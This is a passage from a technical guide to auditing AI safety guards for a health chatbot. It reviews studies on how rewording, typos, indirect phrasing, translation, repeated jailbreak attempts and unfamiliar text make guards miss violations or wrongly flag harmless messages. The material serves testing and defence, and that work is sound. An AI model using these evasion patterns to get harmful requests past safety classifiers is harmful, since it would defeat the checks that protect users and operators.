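A bound on the failure rate computed from a random sample applies only to messages drawn in the same way as the test cases. However large the sample, the bound does not hold against someone who searches for failures. That person can try different wordings, learn from each refusal, and reuse whatever works. A guard that misses only 0.1% of violating prompts in a random sample may miss every prompt this person sends once they have found a weakness.

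A fixed set of attacks has the same limitation. Trajectory Labs optimised its 72 scenarios against an older Claude model, so they were harder than ordinary messages, but they did not adapt to the check under test. A later targeted test of auto mode got a very different result. Heaton (2026) argues in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that both results can be honest, because a fixed list cannot measure how well a defence stops an attack that someone designs after studying it.

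An attack's success rate on a single attempt does not predict its success rate over many attempts. According to VentureBeat, one type of attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt rate therefore understates the risk from repeated attempts, but treating attempts as independent overstates it, since the predicted rate would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. If the claim covers determined users, the auditor can have skilled testers search for failures and report the testers' time, access and findings, but cannot convert the result into a failure rate for the next person who tries.

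## Testing whether rewording or translation changes the verdict

People will ask the health chatbot for the same thing in different ways. One writes a full sentence, another misspells the name of a drug, and a third asks in Spanish. A guard that applies the policy should give the same verdict each time. Recall on the test set cannot show whether it does, because the set usually contains only one wording of each request.

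### Procedure

The auditor starts with a sample of violating and acceptable prompts and writes several variants of each, such as a terse one, a polite one, one with typos and a translation. Anything that affects the correct label must stay the same, such as the drug, dose and stated purpose in a question about drugs. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) required every rewrite to keep file names, dates and amounts, and rejected any that added words of urgency or permission.

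Someone has to confirm that rewording or translating a prompt has not changed its meaning. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, one model rewrote 285 prompts and two models from other developers independently checked the results. They accepted 262, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves. Human review is still worthwhile because a small slip can change the correct label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger checked their Amharic translations and found that "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner".

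Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the auditor also needs a placebo, an edit too trivial to matter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger added a space at the end of the text and removed double spaces. This changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a general model they had prompted to act as a guard. Replacing words with synonyms changed 13.4%. Subtracting the placebo rate gives a placebo-adjusted flip rate of 0.7 percentage points, so almost all of the flips from synonyms were probably noise.

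Running the unchanged text several times measures the guard's own randomness. If the guard flags an item in a share q of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so they disagree half the time on an item it flags in half the runs. A guard that always picks the most likely word should give identical verdicts in repeat runs, but it should still be tested with the placebo. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Nemotron 3.5 30B with this setting, and it changed 4.2% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed.

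A guard that gives every input the same verdict would also have a flip rate of zero, so the auditor should include edits that change the meaning. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of models' clinical decisions, compared paraphrases of each case with a version where the patient had the opposite preference. For the health chatbot, the matched pairs in the test set serve this purpose. The verdict should change when a parent's question about swallowed tablets becomes a question about self-harm.

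An auditor should count flips separately in each direction. Suppose the guard catches 380 of 400 violating prompts, and after rewording it misses ten that it had caught and catches ten that it had missed. Recall is still 95%, but 5% of the verdicts have changed. In *SecJev* (2026), a paper on models that make security decisions, paraphrasing 1,400 questions lowered accuracy by less than one point for each of four models, while between 1.6% and 4.6% of the answers changed. For acceptable prompts, the auditor should also report how many the guard newly flags and how many it newly passes.

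### Rewording the reply that the guard judges

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guards on paraphrased replies. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech data set. The same model paraphrased the replies and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. The guards gave each text a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

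Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got a different label from the original. They grouped the replies by the original's score, and the table gives the percentage that flipped in each group.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
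| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

In the first column, a paraphrase often turned a confident "unsafe" into "safe", but these rates may be based on few replies. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many replies each band contains, and round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest small numbers. They also give a flip rate of 59.09% for all the replies that Llama Guard 3 8B labelled unsafe. This rate could come from as few as 13 flips in 22 replies, although 26 in 44 would fit equally well.

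If there were 22 replies and 13 flipped, at most 18 can have been in the confidently unsafe band, because half of that band did not flip and only nine replies kept their verdict. Nine flips in 18 replies would give a 95% interval of 26% to 74% for the flip rate. Granite Guardian's confidently safe band must contain at least 1,500 replies, because a flip rate as low as 0.06% is impossible with fewer.

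The paper's average flip rates weight each band equally, regardless of how many replies it contains. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average is 44.5%. If that guard labelled 22 replies unsafe and 1,500 safe, the flip rates for those two groups would mean that about 21 of the 1,522 replies flipped, or 1.4%. The actual total could differ, but operators should not read 44.5% as the chance that rewording a reply changes the verdict.

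Some of the flips may also be correct, because some paraphrases changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their meaning judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Its precision was probably higher on the actual paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were that similar. If four in five candidate paraphrases kept their meaning, its precision would be about 96%. But errors still got through. In a test with unusual writing styles, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, which is a reason for the scores to differ.

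Handwritten refusals make a more convincing test, because a refusal should be safe however the assistant phrases it. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98 across many prompts. After at least one prompt, however, it scored that refusal 0.96 lower than a longer one. Such failures seem to be rare but extreme, and an average would hide them.

### Training a guard to be consistent

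Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guards, without new labels, to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. For each set of n paraphrases, they chose a target score t and trained the guard to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and t, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|, where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i.

The choice of target matters because a guard can become consistent by labelling everything safe. With the mean score as the target, the guards flipped least, but they drifted toward "safe" and lost accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. It is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th, slightly on the unsafe side of the median, if the scores are roughly symmetrical.

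With these targets, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five guards and fell by 0.1 for the sixth. But the average again overweights small bands. All six guards flipped less often on replies first labelled unsafe, while five flipped more often on replies first labelled safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0% in the unsafe group and rose from 0.5% to 1.6% in the safe group. If most replies were in the safe group, the total number of flips may have increased.

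The flip rate within a confidence band can fall even when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50% to 3% just by moving many stable replies into that band. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting flips at the operator's threshold for all violating texts and all acceptable ones.

### Rewording the request behind an agent's action

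Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied guards that check an AI agent's actions, such as bank transfers, before the agent carries them out. The guards read the user's request, a record of what the agent had done, and the next action. The test had 1,220 recorded steps based on 58 different requests, and 352 of the steps were unsafe.

The researchers changed only the user's request, rewording it in six English styles and translating it into five languages. The action and the correct label stayed the same, so a verdict that depended only on the action would not change. They tested 19 guards, of which most were general models prompted for the task and four were purpose-built agent guards. The table shows results for eight guards in percentage points, except for the placebo column, which is in per cent.

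| Guard | Flips under placebo | English rewording, above placebo | Translation, above placebo | Change in false-positive rate, Turkish | Change in recall, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | +0.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2 | +0.5 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −4.3 |
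| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | +1.4 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B (purpose-built) | 4.5 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −3.1 |
| AgentDoG 4B (purpose-built) | 2.4 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent 7B (purpose-built) | 1.6 | +3.5 | +7.7 | −3.8 | −1.4 |

Averaged over the six styles, English rewording changed no general model's verdicts more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate, but single styles could have larger effects. Long, polite requests changed 6.1% of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's verdicts, 2.3 points above its placebo rate, and cut its false-positive rate by 4.8 points. The same style raised Qwen 3.5 9B's false-positive rate by 3.0 points. A flip rate pooled across styles can therefore miss a style that makes a guard clearly stricter or more lenient.

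Translation had a larger effect, which grew as the languages became less common in training data. For the nine guards under 13 billion parameters with usable results, the flip rate exceeded the placebo rate by an average of 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. Amharic was the only language in a non-Latin script, so the study cannot separate the effect of the script from that of scarce data.

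The type of error tended to depend on the guard's size. Every significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, such as Nemotron Nano 9B, which lost 7.4 points in Amharic. Larger open models mostly blocked more harmless steps instead. Part of this pattern may come from the guards' performance in English. Gemma 4 26B caught every attack in English but also blocked 34% of harmless steps, so its scores for attacks could fall somewhat before it missed any. Nemotron Nano 9B caught only 54% of attacks in English.

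The purpose-built guards were the least consistent, although their verdicts did not always get worse. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, the most of any guard in any language. It wrongly blocked 44% of harmless steps in English, but that rate was 4 to 8 percentage points lower in the other languages, with no significant loss of recall. Auditors need the labels to tell whether changed verdicts are better, because a flip rate measures only inconsistency.

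A few requests accounted for many of the flips. Translating one request for a hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that the published intervals are probably too narrow, because there were only 58 requests and the intervals group steps by agent run instead of by request.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, almost never changed its verdict when the user's request was reworded in English or translated. It also gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the request. Its consistency therefore shows only that its verdicts did not depend on the request in this test. The agent's record usually contained enough information to judge the action, and in 60% of steps the record repeated most of the request's content words in English.

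These repetitions may also explain some of the flips in other guards. TS-Guard's rate of changed verdicts exceeded its placebo rate by 4.1 points when the record restated the request and by 2.4 points when it did not, perhaps because the English restatement seemed inconsistent with a request in another language. Nemotron 3.5 30B showed the opposite pattern, which could mean that it tends to flag non-English requests whether or not the record restates them. An operator whose agent reasons in the user's language might get different results from either guard.

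### Why the two studies report such different rates

Pinneri and Louizos report that verdicts flipped for half or more of the texts in some groups, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that English rewording had almost no effect on most guards. The results are compatible, partly because the first study changed the text being judged and the second changed only its context. Rewording a request should have little effect on a guard that bases its verdict on the agent's action.

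The studies also differ in how they count flips. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compare one variant at a time with the original, while Pinneri and Louizos count a whole set as flipped if any variant flips. If each of m variants flips independently with probability f, the expected share of flipped sets is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 15 variants that each flip 2% of the time, about 26% of sets would flip.

Flips are rarely independent, because some texts are close to the threshold and flip under many rewordings. If each of 15 variants flipped 2% of texts, the rate per set could range from 2%, if the same texts flipped every time, to 30%, if no text flipped more than once. ShieldAgent's verdicts changed in 2.4% to 7.1% of cases under the six English rewordings, so its flip rate by the method of Pinneri and Louizos would be between 7% and 31%.

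The rate per variant estimates how often a user who chose other words would get a different verdict. The rate per set is more relevant to a user who keeps trying new wordings after a refusal. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical image models, uses the rate per set and also calculates, for a sample of questions, how often two paraphrases get contradictory answers. An auditor who reports a rate per set needs to compare it with the rate for equally large sets of placebo edits. If noise alone changes 2% of verdicts, 15 placebo edits per set could also make 26% of sets flip.

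### Typos and indirect wording

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two versions of a general model on 100 unsafe and 100 safe English prompts. They put one typo into each keyword, using five methods such as swapping two letters or mixing several kinds of error. They also rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand in indirect language, such as euphemisms, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. The table gives percentage error rates for six guards.

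| Guard | Misses, original | Misses, mixed typos | Misses with at least one of five typo methods | Misses, indirect wording | False positives, original | False positives, mixed typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 28 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 20 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
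| MD-Judge | 3 | 25 | 47 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 40 | 48 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Typos don't make the smaller Granite Guardian miss any unsafe prompts, but it flags half of the safe prompts once they contain typos, so it seems to treat bad spelling as a sign of danger. An operator who chose it for its low miss rate might block many people who type badly or are still learning English. The auditor therefore has to test misspelled versions of ordinary health questions as well as violating ones.

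The miss rate for Llama Guard 3 8B depends heavily on the counting rule. Each of the five typo methods made it miss between 6% and 13% of unsafe prompts, and it missed 20% under at least one method. If the misses had been independent across methods, that figure would have been about 39%, so some prompts were evidently much easier to miss than others.

Most of the guards handled indirect wording worse than typos. Indirect wording is also harder to test because a euphemism can make a request ambiguous, so people should relabel these variants without seeing the original. With 100 prompts in each group, small differences between guards may be due to chance. The typos are harsher than ordinary ones because they affect every keyword, including the words that make a request harmful. Bassani and Sanchez also tested deliberately disguised requests, which most of the guards missed far more often than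 requests with ordinary misspellings.

### Testing messages in other languages

The health chatbot's claim covers Spanish, so the auditor needs two kinds of Spanish prompt. Translations of the English test prompts let the auditor compare verdicts on the same request. Prompts that Spanish speakers wrote from scratch show how the guard handles the idioms and spelling of its real users, but any difference from the English results could be due to the content of the prompts rather than the language.

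Translation itself can change a verdict. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) tested five language models on classifying hate speech in Urdu and in English translation. The label changed for 15.9% to 31.6% of texts, with a median of 18.0%. Labels also differed for 13.6% to 23.2% of texts when two different systems produced the English translations, so changing the translation system altered about as many labels as switching from Urdu to English. An auditor could use a second translation as a control.

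Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BabelSafe* without translation. They had language models extract rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation, then write test messages directly in each of 13 language settings. Native speakers agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so two guards that score 90% and 95% may differ mainly in how they handle disputed items. The benchmark leaves out the least-resourced languages, such as Amharic and Swahili.

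Prompts from local writers can expose problems that a vendor's English results would not. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on average but an F1 of only 22.8% on prompts that annotators wrote in Southeast Asian languages. On prompts from Vietnam, its F1 was 40.9% but its AUROC was 96.2%, so a lower threshold would probably help. On prompts from Myanmar, its F1 was zero and its AUROC was 60.3%, so a new threshold would achieve little.

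A low false-positive rate can make a guard look fair to a group it fails to protect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports this problem in five open systems, including two current guards, tested in eleven languages. The test sets contrast hateful statements with harmless ones that contain the same slurs or profanity. The study compared each system's AUROC with the balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless statements passed) of individual native speakers. The systems scored below the native speakers in 51 of 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

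The comparison by Sabadin and colleagues gives the systems an advantage over the native speakers, because the speakers had to give a definite answer, while AUROC does not penalise a badly chosen threshold. The gap between the systems and the speakers would probably be wider in deployment. An auditor's own test set should likewise include harmless uses of alarming words in each language.

In published scores, the size of a language gap also depends on the guard and on how researchers run it. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an F1 for ShieldGemma 9B of 84.1% in English and 40.8% in Arabic, a gap of 43 points. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports 75.8% and 50.9% for the same guard and benchmark, a gap of 25 points. That paper also reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 92.1% in English and 88.4% in Arabic, but only 75.3%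 in Indonesian. Llama Guard 3 8B had a gap of only 3.4 points between English and Arabic because it did poorly in both, with an F1 of 50.0% in English.

F1 alone does not show whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or missed violations. In *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 had 96% precision and 58% recall on PolyGuardPrompts, another multilingual set, so nearly all its errors were missed violations.

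There is less evidence for less widely supported languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared guards' verdicts with human labels on replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen's guard agreed with the labels on all 50 replies in Korean but on only 35 in Swahili (70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%). The human labellers read Korean translations of the replies, so translation errors may have lowered the Swahili score. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that a small guard trained on English and African-language data still did better in English, which suggests that adding some local data does not eliminate the difference in performance between languages.

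*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined how often chatbots gave unsafe answers without a separate guard. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, so auditors should not assume that English is always the safest language. Severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme differences between languages.

### Translating the policy

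The operator of a policy-conditioned guard can also translate the policy. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports a test using English and Farsi questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask. Three chatbots answered 60 questions each, and three guards judged every answer under both an English policy and its Farsi translation.

Glider, a guard that scores answers from 0 to 4, gave 37% to 53% of each chatbot's answers scores that differed by at least two points between the two policies. Mozilla.ai ran Glider only once, so the results don't show how much of the difference was noise. A guard based on GPT-5-nano, which Mozilla.ai ran three times, changed its yes-or-no verdict for 10% to 21% of answers on average. Those figures still include noise. Removing it would require subtracting the rate at which verdicts flip between two runs under the same policy.

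FlowJudge, the third guard, gave scores that differed by two points or more for at most 3.3% of answers. But it rated most answers close to the maximum under both policies, and Mozilla.ai warns that its apparent consistency may just be leniency. Testing it on Farsi answers that clearly break the policy would help show whether it is too lenient. If it rated those highly too, its low rate of disagreement would not be a reason to use it.

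## Testing on unfamiliar kinds of text

A guard may classify every rewording of a familiar request the same way and still fail on a kind of message absent from its development data. After launch, people might paste hospital letters into the health chatbot, or a new pharmacy service might bring in users who write differently. Researchers call such a difference between a guard's development data and its live messages "distribution shift". Before launch, an auditor can estimate its effect by testing the guard on text from sources that its developer did not use. A later section covers how to detect it after launch.

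### How a classifier can learn the source of a text

Suppose a developer trains a detector on harmful requests from one collection and harmless business emails from another. The detector can separate the two perfectly by recognising greetings and signatures. A detector that does this will get a perfect score when tested on other items from the same two collections, although it has learned nothing about harm and would let through a harmful request written as an email.

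*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that public data makes this easy. The study covers detectors of malicious prompts, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, merging two similar ones to leave 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so the source alone determines the label in 11 of the 17.

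The sources are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. A detector of malicious prompts could therefore rely on the source, though this result does not prove that it does.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation holds out a random fifth of the prompts at a time, as in the test of the word-count baseline. Every fifth contains prompts from every dataset, so a detector that recognises a prompt's source dataset does well on every fifth.

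Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the data by source instead. The developer trains a detector on 16 of the 17 datasets and uses it to score the remaining one. After 17 rounds, every prompt has a score from a detector trained without its dataset. Fomin used probes as detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. The chance that a random benign prompt scores above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

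Six of the datasets come with an official test portion, which allows a comparison for each source. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Rest of the dataset used in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role play) | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
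| Enron (business emails) | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The last two columns come from different samples of each dataset, so the small differences for SafeGuard and Deepset mean little. The fall for Jayavibhav is more informative because half of its prompts are benign, so recognising the dataset would not be enough to label them.

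Another possible reason for these falls is that leaving out a dataset can remove the detector's only examples of a particular attack. Fomin found signs of this with AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of plain harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when each was left out in turn, but 44.6% when both were left out together, so the detector had been learning about one from the other.

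The pooled AUROC may also exaggerate the loss, because it combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.6 from one may correspond to 0.4 from another. Pooling is hard to avoid because AUROC is undefined for a dataset that contains only one kind of prompt, but an auditor should also report AUROC within each dataset that contains both kinds.

Fomin tried seven remedies, and none came close to restoring the lost performance. Training the detector with a penalty for any information that revealed the dataset raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.4 points, but the results varied from run to run. Giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, or balancing malicious and benign prompts either made no difference or lowered accuracy by up to one point. On another language model, Gemma 3 27B, switching off 22 features that seemed tied to particular datasets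 gained 0.7 points.

One attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks, fell by 34.4 on a set of attacks through software tools, and fell by 1.75 overall. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. However, when Fomin removed 14 suspected shortcuts from a detector on Llama, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

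### What an auditor can do with a finished guard

Leave-one-dataset-out testing evaluates a training method, because each round produces a new classifier. Retraining a probe takes minutes, but retraining a large guard 17 times could be too expensive. The health chatbot's auditor could ask the vendor to retrain the guard with only one or two sources left out, preferably those most like the chatbot's messages. If the vendor refuses, the auditor can test the finished guard on sources that the vendor confirms it did not use in training.

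*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. It trained the same 8-billion-parameter guard separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
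| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the version trained on matching data leads by 6 to 15 points. Some of that lead may come from the datasets' different labeling rules.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three finished guards on 13 public datasets, giving each dataset equal weight. Average accuracy was 58% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, 68% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Most errors were misses. The guards failed to flag 46% to 59% of the items they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the acceptable ones. But four of the datasets consist of instructions planted in emails, code or the output of software tools, and a guard built to recognise harmful content may not be meant to flag those.

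### When the scores shift but the order holds

Unfamiliar text can lower all of a guard's scores without changing their order much. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports that an early version gave self-harm prompts an average probability of 0.81 in the developer's validation data but only 0.27 in an outside set of 520 prompts. On the outside set, AUROC for self-harm was still 0.94, but average F1 across five categories was 0.178 with the threshold at 0.5. Choosing thresholds on that set raised average F1 to 0.603, although the same prompts were then used for both tuning and testing.

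Choosing a new threshold also requires acceptable messages, and the outside set had none. When the developers tuned a later version on part of that set, the threshold for crime ended up so low that the classifier flagged every safe text they tried. Retuning it on a mixture of safe and unsafe text brought the false-positive rate down to 5.5%, but average F1 on the outside set fell from 0.70 to 0.50. If the health chatbot starts serving a new group of users, the auditor therefore needs their ordinary questions as well as examples of violations.

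### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the guard's training data may have included the public test items, a problem known as benchmark contamination, but says the study cannot prove it.

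The table gives results in per cent for the nine guards in the published comparison. The two recall columns are calculated from the paper's totals and do not appear in the paper. They show ranges because Young does not report how each guard handled the ten acceptable prompts in the new set.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
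| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
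| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 acceptable ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. A classifier that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of about 32 points. Llama Guard 3 8B passes most prompts and caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets, so the change in proportions can explain its whole fall. Qwen3Guard's result needs another explanation, because it caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and only about a third of those in the new one.

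Young recommends judging guards mainly by generalisation rather than overall accuracy, and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 for its small gap. But random guessing would produce no gap, and Granite Guardian 3.2 caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and flagged 34% of the acceptable ones overall.

The new prompts may also be harder, or their labels may not match what the guards' makers meant to detect. Young's printed examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young's error figures imply that guards were supposed to flag most prompts in the categories these two examples come from. Yet under many policies a guard for harmful content would be right to pass both examples, and a health chatbot should answer the second. Young reports high agreement between the labellers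 (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which shows that they applied the same standard but not that the standard suits these guards.

The new set is also small and uniform. More than half of its prompts fall into two categories, requests framed as research and requests framed as business. Young acknowledges that the set may be biased toward attack styles expected to succeed. The guards might have ranked differently on a set written by someone else.

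### How to separate contamination from difficulty

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test items. *Baszta* compared six public Polish benchmarks with its own training data, ignoring only differences in capitalization and spacing. It dropped two of the six because of overlap, which was nearly total in the worst case. But exact matching misses lightly edited copies, so finding no matches does not rule out contamination.

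*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, measures how closely its test items resemble the training data. The guard's developers converted each test item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found the most similar training item. Few user instructions had close matches, but the descriptions of software tools overlapped more. The developers then removed training examples that used tools very similar to those in the tests and retrained the guard. Its scores did not fall consistently, so familiar tools probably do not explain its performance.

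An auditor without access to the training data can compare how the guard performs on published prompts and on newly written ones. Several writers each take a published harmful prompt and write a new one that asks for something equally harmful in a similar style. They also write new versions of acceptable prompts, so that both sets have the same mix of harmful and acceptable prompts. Other people then label all the prompts under the guard's policy without knowing which are new.

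The auditor also needs a guard that its developer released before the published prompts appeared. The following figures are invented.

| Guard | Recall, published prompts | Recall, fresh counterparts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the prompts appeared | 80% | 74% | 6 |
| Released afterwards | 92% | 75% | 17 |

The older guard cannot have trained on the published prompts, so its fall of 6 points suggests that the fresh ones are slightly harder. The newer guard fell 11 points further, and that difference would then come from exposure to the published prompts or to similar text. This assumes that the harder wording affects both guards equally, which the auditor can check by testing more guards of each age. Retraining the newer guard without the published prompts would show whether it had memorised them or had learned their general style. Young's study has neither matched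 prompts nor a comparison by release date, so the cause of Qwen3Guard's fall remains unknown.

### A test outside the detector's purpose

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested an injection detector from the security company Protect AI on two sets of prompts. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts generated by a language model, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 harmful and harmless requests. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorised its training data.

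Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* suggests a simpler explanation. It describes a detector of English prompt injections that "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful items in JBB-Behaviors mostly ask directly for something forbidden, such as a defamatory article, and contain no injected instructions. The detector could flag none of them and still work as intended. Fomin also found, on other data, that it caught none of the plain harmful requests.

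The zero is also an artefact of the scoring. Neves and colleagues say they report the best F1 over a range of thresholds. Half of the test set is harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.67. Their range must not have included one that low. Their own detector, GuardNet, scored 0.71, only slightly better than flagging everything, and flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

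There is better evidence that Protect AI's detector generalises poorly. In Fomin's tests it caught only 8% of indirect injections, which attackers plant in emails or documents, although it is designed to detect injections. Protect AI reports 99.7% recall on 20,000 prompts from datasets it did not use in training, but those datasets evidently did not represent the injections in Fomin's collection. Before testing a guard on unfamiliar text, the auditor should identify which items its developer says it covers, and count only those toward the pass rule.

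### Specialist domains

The same question applies to professional language. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards in eight domains on texts generated from written policies. The table shows recall in per cent for seven of the guards in five of the domains. Private messaging represents the social media domain.

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
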